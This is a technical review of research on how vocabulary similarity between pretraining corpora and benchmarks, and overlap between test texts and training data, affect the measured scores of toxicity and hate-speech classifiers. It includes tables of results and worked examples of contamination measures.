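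The team then tested the models on ten general benchmarks, without fine-tuning or example questions. Nine were multiple-choice tests, and the tenth, LAMBADA, tested how well the models predicted the last word of a passage. These are some of the results for the largest model:

| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 11.19 bits, 73.7% | 11.55 bits, 70.2% | 11.65 bits, 60.8% |
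| SciQ (science) | 11.47 bits, 90.8% | 11.86 bits, 89.7% | 12.03 bits, 83.9% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 11.21 bits, 46.6% | 11.06 bits, 48.5% | 11.04 bits, 49.0% |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 11.62 bits, 75.1% | 11.49 bits, 75.9% | 11.39 bits, 76.3% |
| SWAG (what happens next) | 11.41 bits, 49.4% | 11.10 bits, 52.8% | 11.24 bits, 50.9% |

In every row, lower cross-entropy goes with higher accuracy. FineWeb-Edu is best for science questions and worst for the other three benchmarks, so the pattern can't be explained by one corpus being better overall. The same relationship held for the other benchmarks and model sizes, with one exception. OpenWebText was slightly closer to SWAG than C4 was, but the small model trained on it scored about one point lower.

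The smallest differences are not strong evidence. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were between 24% and 25% for the largest model, about what guessing would produce. The corpora also differ in more than word frequencies. FineWeb-Edu probably contains more of the facts needed to answer science questions, as well as more of the words used in them.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether other measures could put DCLM, C4 and FineWeb-Edu in the right order on the nine multiple-choice benchmarks. Cross-entropy ordered them correctly on all nine. An ordinary cosine between word frequencies, cross-entropy for word pairs and a measure based on three-word sequences were each correct on seven, and TF-IDF cosine was correct on one. Three corpora can be ordered in six ways, so random guessing would be correct on one or two benchmarks on average.

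That is a poor result for the kind of measure Yang and colleagues used on the Korean corpora, but it may not apply directly. Yang and colleagues averaged the similarity of separate texts, whereas Kim and colleagues compared total word counts. Cross-entropy also has problems with Korean. Kim and colleagues split text at spaces and leave it to later work to handle languages that build long words from many parts.

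### Selecting documents by word frequency

Comparing whole corpora leaves many possible explanations, so Kim and colleagues also changed the word frequencies within a single corpus. They pooled the text of seven of the benchmarks as a target. Then they calculated how the corpus's cross-entropy with the target would change if they removed each document, and discarded the documents that raised it most. They trained models of 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from what was left, in most cases three times with different random seeds. These are the average results for DCLM:

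| Documents kept | Cross-entropy with target | Accuracy on the 7 target benchmarks | Accuracy on 4 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.08 bits | 58.9% | 46.6% |
| 80% | 10.93 bits | 61.0% | 46.0% |
| 60% | 10.87 bits | 61.9% | 47.3% |
| 40% | 10.84 bits | 62.2% | 46.3% |
| 20% | 10.80 bits | 62.5% | 46.2% |

Accuracy on the target benchmarks rises steadily as cross-entropy falls, by about 14 percentage points per bit (correlation −0.997). Accuracy on the other four benchmarks shows no trend. On FineWeb-Edu, accuracy rose by about 8 points per bit, and most of the gain came from discarding the first 20% of documents.

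The correlation is striking, but it comes from only five points, which span 0.27 bits and 3.6 percentage points. The slope of 14 points per bit is therefore not a reliable guide to gaps of one or two bits. The difference between the two corpora also shows that no single conversion from bits to accuracy holds for every corpus.

Selecting documents to match different benchmarks gave mixed results. Kim and colleagues selected documents for BoolQ, SocialIQA and LAMBADA, and trained models of 3.33 billion parameters on them. On the original seven benchmarks, these models scored about 1.7 points lower than models trained on random documents. Selecting for the original seven had raised those scores by 3.3 points with documents from DCLM and 1.8 with documents from FineWeb-Edu. This suggests that the benefit depends on which benchmarks the documents are selected to match. But on the three new benchmarks,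 documents selected for the original seven helped nearly as much as documents selected for the new ones (1.0 points against 1.2 with DCLM).

It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from word frequencies themselves, because documents that use a benchmark's words at similar rates are likely to share its topics and style too. A selection method based on sentence embeddings lowered DCLM's cross-entropy by only 0.09 bits, which would predict a gain of about 1.3 points at the slope above, but it raised accuracy on the target benchmarks by 4.1 points. That was slightly more than selection by word frequency achieved, although word frequency did better in the other three combinations of corpus and model size. Filtering by three-word sequences also lowered cross-entropy less than filtering by single words, yet one training run with each method gave exactly the same average accuracy. Lower cross-entropy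 may therefore partly reflect other kinds of similarity that improve scores.

Copied test questions probably don't explain the advantage over random selection. Kim and colleagues searched for shared sequences of 13 words and found them in fewer than 0.3% of the questions in nine of 12 benchmarks. They removed the affected questions, 161 of 36,934 for DCLM, and the advantage stayed almost the same (4.13 points before and 4.16 after, in a comparison of single runs). They also deleted every DCLM document that shared such a sequence with a benchmark, selected again and retrained, and the advantage fell to 3.40 points. Some of that drop may be ordinary variation between runs.

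The word counts for the target included test questions but not their answers. When the team recalculated the cross-entropy using only the benchmarks' training questions, the difference between selected and random documents fell only slightly, from 0.274 bits to 0.267. The selected documents were therefore also closer than random ones to similar questions outside the tests.

Cross-entropy does not predict every ability. On BLiMP, a test of English grammar, the model trained on the closest corpus scored 61%, while the other two scored about 81%. Word counts don't capture word order. This matters for toxicity because "you are an idiot" and "are you an idiot" have identical word counts, as do many pairs of sentences that differ in who insults whom.

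### Comparing different benchmarks

Yauney and colleagues tested the common assumption that models do better on tasks that resemble their pretraining data. They first kept the task the same and changed the language. In one task, the model had to decide which of two online forums a post came from. Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model pretrained mostly on English, did best on the original English posts, which were also by far the closest to its corpus in word frequencies. As the team translated more of each post into another language, accuracy tended to fall gradually. A second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, gave similar results for languages written in the Latin alphabet.

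The relationship mostly disappeared when they compared different tasks. They measured similarity in six ways on BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of multiple-choice tasks. One measure was Kullback–Leibler divergence for word pairs, and the others used sentence embeddings or perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. They tested Pythia without example questions and two versions of another model, T5, with and without them. None of the 30 correlations was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

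This standard was hard to meet with so few tasks. For Flan-T5, a version of T5 with extra training on instructions, the correlation between divergence and accuracy was −0.67 without examples and −0.64 with two. Both correlations are fairly strong and in the expected direction, but neither counted as significant. For the ordinary T5, which had the same pretraining corpus, the correlations were close to zero. Yauney and colleagues point out that a model that does badly on every task cannot show much effect of similarity. Pythia's scores on these tasks were all fairly close to chance.

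They also compared each question with the most similar document in the whole pretraining corpus. Questions that Pythia answered correctly were no closer to the corpus than those it got wrong. The same was true of a T5 model fine-tuned on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes sentiment classification. Similarity to the fine-tuning examples made no visible difference either.

Across the BIG-bench Lite tasks, no two similarity measures had a statistically significant correlation, so a task could seem close to the corpus by its word pairs and distant by its embeddings. A claim that a benchmark is "similar to the pretraining data" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

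### Why the two studies disagree

The main differences in design are as follows:

| | Kim and colleagues | Yauney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Pretraining corpus | Mainly the task or question |
| What stayed the same | Benchmark and training settings | Model and its corpus |
| What they compared | Whole corpora, or selections from one corpus | Whole tasks and individual questions |
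| How they scored models | Most likely answer, without fine-tuning | Prompting, or fine-tuning on GLUE |

The first difference probably matters most, because tasks vary greatly in difficulty for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. In an example from Yauney and colleagues, it is easy to tell whether a post came from a cycling forum or a computer science forum, but almost impossible to tell whether it was written before or after noon, even though the posts are about equally similar to the corpus in both tasks.

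The results from Kim and colleagues show the same thing when compared across benchmarks instead of corpora. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 91% on SciQ, with a cross-entropy of 11.47 bits, but 47% on HellaSwag, with a lower cross-entropy of 11.21 bits. Across the nine multiple-choice benchmarks, the rank correlation between its cross-entropy and accuracy is 0.15, which is close to zero and has the opposite sign from the one expected. The strong relationship appears only when different corpora are compared on the same benchmark.

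Looking at individual questions has another weakness. In a corpus of millions of documents, nearly every question has a document on the same subject, so similarity to the closest document is high whether or not the model answers correctly. A single close match does not show how much text of that kind the model trained on, which is similar to the problem with vocabulary coverage.

The scoring method may also have contributed. In the multiple-choice tests that Kim and colleagues used, the model picks the answer whose words it assigns the highest probability, so word frequencies in its corpus can affect the choice directly. A fine-tuned classifier learns to output a label, so the probability of particular words doesn't determine its answer. But this difference can't explain why Yauney and colleagues found so little in tests with prompting. Kim and colleagues found that the advantage of selected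 documents persisted with five example questions in the prompt.

Yauney and colleagues did not claim to have disproved the link. They suggested pretraining models on corpora built to be more or less similar to particular tasks, and Kim and colleagues later did essentially that. The later design is more relevant to this report's problem of comparing classifiers on one toxicity benchmark.

### Evidence from specialised text

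Similarity also predicted results in an experiment that included toxicity datasets. In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) continued pretraining the standard BERT model separately on each of seven small text collections. They then tested each version on nine tasks. Four of these involved detecting toxic comments and identifying the type of toxicity in each of two datasets, Wiki Toxic and Civil Comments. For each task, they trained simple classifiers on the model's representations, without further changing the model, using 100 to 1,000 labelled texts.

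Greater coverage of single words and word sequences went with larger improvements over ordinary BERT, with a rank correlation of 0.74. A second measure, based on the average difference in frequency, had a correlation of 0.57. Continued pretraining on text from the same toxicity dataset, excluding its test set, raised average F1 from about 50 to 55 on Wiki Toxic and from 24 to 26 on Civil Comments.

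Coverage was informative here because the collections were small, from 56,000 to 100 million words, and many word sequences in the tasks did not occur in them. The comparison also included collections taken from the same datasets as the tasks. Pairs of a task and a collection from the same dataset should have both high similarity and large gains, which may have strengthened the correlation. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni did not fine-tune the models, so their results may overstate the benefit that would remain after fine-tuning.

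Measures that give similar results in a controlled test can give different results on real text. The 2026 pretraining experiments in which five measures ranked chemistry, music and mathematics differently also included a controlled test with English and Japanese. The researchers varied the share of Japanese in the pretraining text from 0% to 10% and measured how much adding English–Japanese translations before fine-tuning improved the model. All five measures predicted the improvement well, with correlations above 0.85 in absolute value.

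On the real subjects, the correlation for single-word Jensen–Shannon divergence was only 0.32. For a measure based on how easily a classifier could tell two collections apart, the correlation fell from 0.90 in the Japanese test to −0.98. With only three subjects, these correlations are very imprecise, and a single unusual collection can reverse the sign. But the contrast with the Japanese test makes sense, because adding Japanese changes the text in one obvious way that any reasonable measure will detect. Chemistry texts, musical notation and mathematical proofs differ from web pages in several ways at once, and each measure weights those differences differently.

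Pretraining corpora for toxicity classifiers are more like the second case. Forum comments differ from encyclopedia articles in slang, length, grammar, topic and hostility. Two measures could easily identify different corpora as the closest to a benchmark without either being wrong.

### Testing the effect on toxicity classifiers

Kim and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the effect of word frequencies survives further training. Fine-tuning might remove the effect, although it did not remove the differences that Longpre and colleagues produced by filtering out toxic text. Yauney and colleagues mention, without further details, that vocabulary overlap did not correlate with the scores of fine-tuned models in data from earlier experiments on specialised pretraining.

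For now, applying the general-benchmark results to fine-tuned toxicity classifiers is an inference. An experiment could test it directly:

1. Choose two sets of comments, A and B, on the same topic but from communities with different slang. Have the same annotators label both under the same rules, and divide each set into training and test comments.
2. Take one large pool of text and remove documents that share long word sequences with either set. From the rest, select three corpora of equal size: one with low cross-entropy to A, one with low cross-entropy to B, and one at random. Use only the training comments to calculate word frequencies.
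3. Match the three corpora as closely as possible in document length, topic and share of toxic text.
4. Pretrain the same model from scratch on each corpus, with the same tokenizer and several random seeds.
5. Fine-tune every model on the same labelled comments, half from A and half from B, and calculate AUC on both test sets.

If similar word frequencies improve scores, each model should outscore the other on the benchmark it was pretrained for. If one model scores higher on both, its corpus is probably better for toxicity in general. If their scores are the same, fine-tuning may have removed the advantage, or there may never have been one. Repeating step 5 with 100, 1,000 and all the labelled comments would help to distinguish these two explanations.

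The test sets would need to be much larger than the BEEP! development set, which has 471 comments. If two models classify 10% of comments differently, the standard error of the gap between their accuracies is about √(0.1 / n), where n is the number of comments. That is 1.5 percentage points for 471 comments and 0.45 for 5,000. The change in this gap between two test sets of equal size has a standard error 1.4 times as large, or 2.1 and 0.63 points. With 5,000 comments in each set, the experiment could reliably detect a change of about two points if results varied little between random seeds.

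## Finding benchmark texts inside training data

To check whether a corpus contains a benchmark's own texts, researchers search it for long runs of words from each text, since word-frequency measures cannot show this. Using this method, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) found in *Self-Train, Then Buy* that between a third and three-fifths of the test texts in three popular hate speech benchmarks occur in Dolma 1.7, the pretraining corpus of the open language model OLMo.

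Training on a text does not necessarily raise a model's score on that text. In *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, Dubey (2024) gave models a little extra pretraining before fine-tuning them. Pretraining on unlabelled test texts helped no more than pretraining on other texts from the same dataset.

### Matching runs of words

The usual search has four steps:

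1. Normalise the benchmark text, for example by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation, so that trivial differences do not hide a copy.
2. Cut it into overlapping runs of n words, often 8 or 13. These runs are called n-grams, and a text of k words has k − n + 1 of them.
3. Look up each run in the corpus, after normalising the corpus in the same way.
4. Flag the text if enough of its runs occur there.

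After step 1, the invented comment about the singer reads "this singer is a total clown lol back to karaoke". Its ten words contain three runs of eight consecutive words. The first is "this singer is a total clown lol back", and each of the other two starts one word after the previous run.

Searching for short runs of words produces false alarms. "I don't know what you are talking about" has eight words, and any large web corpus will contain it many times. Searching for long runs misses edited copies. If a text has 25 words or fewer, every 13-word run in it includes the middle word, so changing that word prevents any match. With 8-word runs, the same is true of texts of up to 15 words. Many tweets are that short, and a benchmark builder who replaces a username or a link with a placeholder may change the middle word.

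Developers have settled on different compromises. These are some of the rules that Zhang and colleagues collected:

| Model | Length of run | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 to 13 tokens | any match |
| GPT-4 | 50 characters | any match among three runs chosen at random |
| PaLM | 8 tokens | share of the item's runs that match |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 tokens | share of the item's tokens inside matching runs, with a different threshold for each benchmark |

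Apple filtered benchmark text out of its data before training and ignored very common runs of words, which avoids some false matches. Developers use many different rules to detect overlap, so a contamination rate of 5% from one may not mean the same as 5% from another.

### Scoring a match

Zhang and colleagues define three measures. Let G(x) be the set of n-grams in a benchmark item x, and G(C) the set of n-grams in the corpus C. Then

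binary overlap = 1 if G(x) and G(C) share at least one n-gram, otherwise 0

n-gram overlap = |G(x) ∩ G(C)| / |G(x)|

token overlap = tokens of x that lie in at least one matching n-gram / all tokens of x

Suppose a corpus contains "is a total clown lol" but nothing else from the comment about the singer. With n = 3 and whole words as tokens, three of the comment's eight n-grams match, covering five of its ten words. Binary overlap is therefore 1, n-gram overlap is 3/8 (0.375), and token overlap is 5/10 (0.5). Token overlap is higher here because n-grams such as "this singer is" and "clown lol back" don't match, although each contains part of the copied phrase.

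Zhang and colleagues call the second measure "Jaccard overlap", but it divides by the number of n-grams in the item, whereas the usual Jaccard similarity divides by the number found in either the item or the corpus. An item that the corpus contains in full therefore scores 1, however large the corpus is.

Binary overlap can be misleading for comments, because people quote other texts. Zhang and colleagues looked at matches between several benchmarks and the Pile. Their example from CivilComments, a set of comments from news sites, is a sentence from a news report about the removal of Confederate statues in Baltimore. An example from RealToxicityPrompts also comes from the news, and one from a collection of tweets is a song lyric. If a 60-word comment quotes 15 words of an article in the training data and adds an insult, its binary overlap with 13-word runs is 1, even though the model may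 never have trained on the insult. The comment's n-gram overlap is only 3/48, or 0.06, and its token overlap is 0.25.

These measures are little use for finding leaked labels. In a question-answering benchmark, researchers can search for the answer as well as the question, but the "answer" in a toxicity benchmark is a word such as "offensive", which occurs in every large corpus. To detect label leakage, researchers have to find the comment first and then read the text around it.

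### Searching a large corpus

The simplest program, which Zhang and colleagues provide as pseudocode, stores all the benchmark's n-grams in memory and reads the corpus once, marking each one it finds. This works well for a few benchmarks, but checking another one means reading the whole corpus again.

An index makes it possible to search the training data without reading it all again. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) used an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. To find a phrase, the program looks up the documents that contain all the words in the phrase, then checks whether they occur in the right order.

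Shubeli and colleagues used infini-gram, which relies on a different structure, a suffix array. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, a program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats with the remaining half. Searching a corpus of 3 trillion tokens takes only about 42 such steps.

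Elazar and colleagues also found that a run of ten question marks occurs about 9 million times in C4. If a program treats each question mark as a token, any comment that ends in ten of them will have a matching 10-gram, which is a good reason to remove punctuation before searching.

A result for one corpus is a poor guide to another, even if both come from the web. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* lists matches for successive web crawls. It flags 0.7% of the questions in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, in one crawl from 2025 and 74.2% in the next crawl on the list. None of its 24 core benchmarks tests toxicity detection, although outsiders can submit others.

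### Hate speech benchmarks in Dolma

Shubeli and colleagues mainly studied how to adapt a hate speech classifier to a new dataset using labels from a language model. The benchmarks were older than the language models, so the team wanted to know whether the models' training data included them. They could check this for OLMo because its developers publish its training data.

A search for 13-word runs alone would have missed many tweets. The comment about the singer has ten words, so it has no 13-word runs at all, and its binary overlap would be 0 even if the corpus contained the whole comment. The team therefore counted a text as present if either the whole text or any 13-word run from it occurred in Dolma. The table also shows how well the 7-billion-parameter OLMo did when the team prompted it to classify the test texts:

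| Benchmark | Test texts | Share found in Dolma 1.7 | Approximate number | AUC of OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (tweets) | 1,781 | 55.6% | 990 | 0.924 |
| HatEval (tweets about women and immigrants) | 2,000 | 60.0% | 1,200 | 0.820 |
| HateXplain (Twitter and Gab posts) | 2,934 | 33.7% | 989 | 0.875 |

These are the team's own test sets, which differ from the official ones. The HatEval texts in the table, for example, come from the published training data.

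The percentages could be too high or too low as a measure of copying. A very short tweet such as "what an idiot" will occur in Dolma whether or not anybody copied it from Twitter. But a whole-text search misses a tweet if a single word differs. Differences in how the benchmark builders cleaned their texts could therefore explain part of the gap between HatEval and HateXplain.

Shubeli and colleagues do not report how the texts got into Dolma. Most tweets never appear on another web page, so copies of the benchmark files are a plausible source, and those files would normally include the labels. The team could test this by reading the text around each match, but they give no figures for labels in Dolma.

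It does report on labels in OLMo's post-training data, which developers use after pretraining to teach a model to follow instructions. Between 0.2% and 0.7% of the test texts appear there, mostly in classification exercises that include the label. This is clear evidence of small-scale label leakage. For HateXplain, 0.7% of the test set is about 20 posts. If a model would otherwise classify 80% of those posts correctly, memorizing all 20 labels would raise its accuracy on the whole test set by about 0.14 percentage points.

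### Why matched texts are hard to compare with the rest

If OLMo had memorised the matched texts in a useful way, it might classify them more accurately than the others. Shubeli and colleagues found no consistent difference in accuracy. They conclude that this neither shows nor rules out memorisation, because the two groups also differ in class balance and text type.

An invented example shows how much class balance alone can matter. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of hateful texts and 70% of harmless ones, and has memorised nothing. If 70% of the matched texts are hateful but only 40% of the others are, its accuracy is

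matched texts: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%

other texts: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%

A reader could easily mistake the six-point gap for an effect of memorisation. If the two mixtures were swapped, the matched texts would score 78% and the others 84%. If memorisation then added six points to the matched texts, both groups would score 84%, and comparing their scores would not reveal the effect.

Researchers can remove this problem by comparing matched and unmatched texts separately within the hateful and harmless groups. But matched texts may also be shorter, better known or more explicit, which could make them easier to classify. The surest test is to train the same model with and without the benchmark texts.

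The scores for whole benchmarks don't show whether overlap affects performance either. OLMo-7B did worst on HatEval, which has the largest share of its texts in Dolma, but that may be because HatEval is harder.

### A cleaned version of ToxiGen

Shubeli and colleagues also repeated their experiments on a benchmark from which they had removed the overlapping texts. They chose the human-labelled part of ToxiGen, whose statements a language model had written. It has 940 test texts, plus a pool of 8,840 others that the team used for adapting classifiers. (The pool originally had another 120 texts, which the team removed because they were also in the test set.)

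The team fixed its rule before seeing any results. It removed a text if the whole of it occurred in Dolma or, for texts of at least 13 words, if any 13-word run did:

| | Test texts | Pool texts |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 940 | 8,840 |
| Removed for a whole-text match | 32 | 483 |
| Removed for a 13-word match | 28 | 345 |
| Left | 880 | 8,012 |

Searches of OLMo's post-training data found no matches for any of the 8,892 remaining texts.

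To see how much the result depended on the matching rule, the team tried another one, which ignored capital letters and punctuation and flagged a text if at least 70% of its 8-word runs occurred in Dolma. A 20-word text has 13 such runs, so at least ten had to match. This rule flagged none of the 880 test texts and only 16 texts from the rest of the pool, and those 16 were brief or formulaic. A looser 8-word rule would have flagged about half of all the texts, mostly because they contain ordinary English phrases. Using it could therefore lead a team to report massive contamination in a set that contains almost no copies.

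On the 880 cleaned test texts, OLMo-7B had an AUC of 0.870 (95% interval 0.842 to 0.896). It can therefore detect hateful statements that the search did not find word for word in its training data. Shubeli and colleagues give no score for the uncleaned set, so there is no direct measure of how much the 60 removed texts would have raised the AUC.

The 60 removed texts can't have had a large effect on OLMo-7B's AUC, though. About 43% of the cleaned texts are hateful, which makes 378 hateful and 502 harmless texts. Even if the model had correctly ranked every hateful–harmless pair that includes a removed text, adding the 60 back would have raised its AUC by less than 0.02, whatever their labels. The possible effect is much larger for the three older benchmarks, where a third or more of the texts match.

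The cleaning also barely changes vocabulary overlap. Removing 60 statements from the test set does not affect how often the words in the other 880 appear in Dolma, which contains billions of documents.

### Pretraining on unlabelled test texts

Dubey's experiments come closer to isolating the effect of copies. Some benchmarks publish their test texts without labels, and researchers can use them for extra pretraining. Dubey tested whether doing so gives a model an unfair advantage.

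For each of 25 English classification tasks, one study drew three separate random samples from the same dataset: 50 or 100 labelled texts for fine-tuning, 50 to 500 test texts, and an equal number of extra texts. It compared three versions of a model: one with further pretraining on the test texts without their labels, one with further pretraining on the extra texts, and one with no further pretraining. The study fine-tuned all three on the same labelled texts and scored them on the same test texts. It repeated this with 20 to 100 different sets of samples, depending on their size, for both BERT and GPT-2.

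The table shows the range of average results over the different sample sizes, in percentage points of accuracy:

| | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from pretraining on extra texts | 3.5 to 6.2 | 2.2 to 6.3 |
| Further gain from using the test texts instead | −0.39 to 0.48 | −0.21 to 0.18 |

Extra pretraining clearly helped, but training on the test texts rather than similar ones made no consistent difference. The average difference was positive for 12 tasks and negative for 13, and it was below one point for every task.

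Two of the 25 tasks concern hate speech. One uses the English part of FRENK, a dataset of socially unacceptable posts, and the other uses a set of labelled tweets. Dubey does not discuss them separately, but neither showed a significant advantage from pretraining on test texts. These are only two tasks, and the experiment could have missed a small effect because no test sample had more than 500 texts.

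Dubey tried several ways to make an advantage appear. He trained GPT-2 on the unlabelled texts for two passes instead of one, which made the extra pretraining harmful, but equally so with either set of texts. He also pretrained Mistral 7B, a larger model, on complete prompts that included the test texts and the list of possible answers, then prompted it without fine-tuning. The extra pretraining improved accuracy, but again the test texts had no advantage over the others.

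A test can correctly detect contamination even when the benchmark score is not inflated. Dubey applied a published statistical test to two versions of Mistral 7B on a news classification task. The test indicated contamination in the version pretrained on unlabelled test texts (p = 0.015) but not in the other (p = 0.33). Yet the measured advantage from pretraining on those texts was indistinguishable from zero on that task.

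These results may not apply to OLMo and Dolma, because Dubey did not study test texts in a model's initial pretraining. There, they would make up a far smaller share of the data but might occur many times. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, a large corpus, were duplicates. Copies of test texts in a real corpus may also include labels, which Dubey deliberately left out.

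The first row of the table is more relevant to vocabulary overlap than the second. A few hundred unlabelled texts from the same dataset raised accuracy by several points. None of them was in the test set, but they shared its vocabulary, style and topics. Dubey points out that if a model improves only on texts from the benchmark's own source, its higher score is a poor guide to how it will do on other texts.

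The size of the gain may not carry over to BEEP!, because Dubey's models had at most 100 labelled examples and BEEP! provides nearly 8,000. His experiments also give a reason to be cautious about the Korean comparison, in which each model has only one score. Dubey found no significant effect when he used all the repeats, but when he reanalysed his results using only one set of samples per task, he had a 47% chance of finding a "significant" effect in either direction.

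### Safety classifiers trained on public data

A toxicity classifier can also encounter test texts during fine-tuning, when they always come with labels. The risk is higher for developers who combine many public datasets, because the same post may be in one dataset's training set and another's test set. When Edman and colleagues pooled the training data from 36 hate speech datasets, they removed 25,147 duplicates, or 3.7% of the total. In 75 cases, two datasets had conflicting labels for whether the same text was hateful or offensive. Removing duplicates within the training data doesn't remove texts that also appear in a test set, so developers have to search for those separately.

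Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, report such a search for their own safety classifier, which screens messages to and from chatbots in Russian and English. They compared 736,803 texts from its training data with the benchmarks they had used to score it. They counted a benchmark item if it matched exactly or if a large enough share of its word runs did:

| Benchmark | Share of items found in the training data |
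|---|---|
| Russian prompt injection (attempts to override a chatbot's instructions) | 27.1% |
| Aegis-2.0, prompts | 21.3% |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.42% |

The figure for ToxicChat covers all 10,166 items in a release of the dataset, not just the 5,083 that the team used for scoring.

The team had tried to keep Aegis-2.0 out of the training data. Its first filter compared runs of four characters and would have deleted 92% to 96% of the candidate texts, so the team replaced it with one that compared runs of three words. But at the stage that supplied most of the data, the team deleted only exact copies of at least 40 characters and marked near-copies for later inspection. A stricter rule had removed too many harmless Russian examples, which the team had matched in topic to harmful ones. A safety classifier needs such pairs to learn the difference between harmful and harmless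 text, and a filter based on shared words tends to remove them.

A major limitation of the search is that it matches words within one language, so it cannot detect benchmark items that appear in the training data only in translation. The team found 27.1% of the Russian prompt-injection items in the training data, but only 0.07% of their English translations. A model that can read both languages may still do better on the English version if it trained on the Russian originals.

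Oblakov and colleagues then removed overlapping items from the benchmarks and scored their classifier again. Aegis-2.0 has 1,964 test prompts, and 199 of them had exact copies in the training data. Removing those 199 prompts raised F1 only from 0.8229 to 0.8230. When the team also removed every prompt with at least half of its word sequences in the training data, 1,570 prompts were left, and F1 fell to 0.809. Removing overlapping items changed F1 by at most 0.017 on ToxicChat and by less than 0.005 on OpenAI Moderation.

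The results for Aegis-2.0 give little sign that the classifier memorised labels. If it had, removing the exact copies should have lowered its score the most. Instead, the score fell only when the near-copies were removed, and these may just be easier to classify, perhaps because they follow common patterns. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one for OLMo, since the removed prompts may differ from the rest in other ways. If the exact copies were unusually difficult, remembered labels could have raised the score on them to about the average.

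The small changes also don't show whether the classifier's position relative to its competitors is fair, because Oblakov and colleagues rescored only their own model. The other classifiers have different training data, with unknown overlaps, so removing the same prompts could change their scores by more or less.

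## Telling an inflated score from a real advantage

A model pretrained on news comments may be unusually good at spotting toxic news comments. Whether its benchmark score is inflated depends on what someone concludes from it. A news site choosing a moderation tool can mostly trust the score, but a researcher who treats it as a measure of general skill at detecting hate speech will overestimate the model.

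High scores also have causes unrelated to pretraining, such as repeated authors or duplicated texts. In the experiments that allow a comparison, these raised scores far more than pretraining on similar text did.

### Defining inflation

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare benchmarks to psychological tests and treat validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the score itself. A score estimates how well a model would do on new texts from the same source if the test texts played no part in building the model, are independent random draws from one population, and are numerous enough. Conclusions about any other texts need further assumptions.

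Inflation therefore needs a target, the text that the benchmark is supposed to represent. For a model f,

inflation(f) = B(f) − T(f)

where B(f) is the model's expected score on the benchmark and T(f) is its expected score on the target text. AUC is a better metric for this than F1, which also changes with the share of toxic texts.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, define inflation more narrowly, as a model's score on part of TruthfulQA minus its score on new questions written to match that part. TruthfulQA is a public test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The researchers accepted the new set only when people, a fine-tuned BERT and two other tests could not distinguish it from the old one. Inflation was 13.1 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

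If H(f) is the expected score on a new set of this kind, then

B(f) − T(f) = [B(f) − H(f)] + [H(f) − T(f)].

B(f) − H(f) measures the effect of copied test texts, leaked labels and repeated tuning on the same benchmark. H(f) − T(f) measures the effect of differences between the benchmark's kind of text and the target. Vocabulary overlap should help a model as much on the new set as on the old one, so it affects H(f) − T(f) rather than B(f) − H(f). A model could therefore have no inflation in the narrower sense, B(f) − H(f), and still do much worse on other websites than on the benchmark.

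### One lead, two conclusions

Suppose one model learned from news comments and another from an encyclopedia. These are invented AUC scores:

| | Benchmark of news comments | A news site's own comments | Hate speech from many sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-comment model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Encyclopedia model | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

For the news site, neither score is inflated, and the news-comment model is the right choice. Its advantage is real even if it comes entirely from familiarity with the slang, because pretraining on unlabelled comments doesn't expose the model to the toxicity labels, and knowing how a site's readers talk helps a moderator do the job.

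For someone who wants a general hate speech detector, the news-comment model's score is inflated by 0.08 and the encyclopedia model's by 0.02. The benchmark would lead them to choose the worse model. This matters because people often cite a benchmark as a test of "hate speech detection" without specifying a website.

Even the news site should be a little cautious if it wants to moderate today's comments on every subject, because BEEP! contains older comments on entertainment news. Some of the model's advantage may also have faded as slang changed.

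Inflation misleads a comparison only when it differs between models:

gap change = [B(f) − B(g)] − [T(f) − T(g)] = inflation(f) − inflation(g)

In the example, the difference in inflation is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. This is larger than the news-comment model's benchmark lead of 0.04, so the ranking reverses. If overlap had raised both scores by 0.08, the ranking would not have changed. The 0.0360 change in the gap between KcBERT-Large and KoELECTRA is also a difference in inflation, but only if APEACH is a fair sample of the target text.

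### Mistakes in splitting the data

In 2019, Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-examined two leading systems, published in 2017 and 2018. Both had reported F1 scores above 90% on a Twitter dataset by Waseem and Hovy. The table gives macro-F1 in the replications:

| Evaluation | 2017 system | 2018 system |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 93.1 | 94.5 |
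| Corrected method | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Test tweets from new authors | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Test tweets from another dataset, HatEval | 47.5 | 47.2 |

(The systems had to distinguish racist, sexist and other tweets in the top two rows, but only hateful and harmless ones in the rest.)

The 2017 system learned its word representations from all the labelled tweets, including the test tweets. When Arango and colleagues restricted this step to the training tweets, macro-F1 fell by 20 points.

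The developers of the 2018 system copied hateful tweets to balance the classes before dividing the data into training and test sets. Suppose there are three copies of each hateful tweet, and each copy has a 15% chance of going into the test set. For any copy in the test set, the chance that the other two are also there is 0.15², or about 2%, so about 98% of the hateful test copies have a duplicate in the training set. A program that flagged only tweets labeled hateful in the training set would score almost perfectly.

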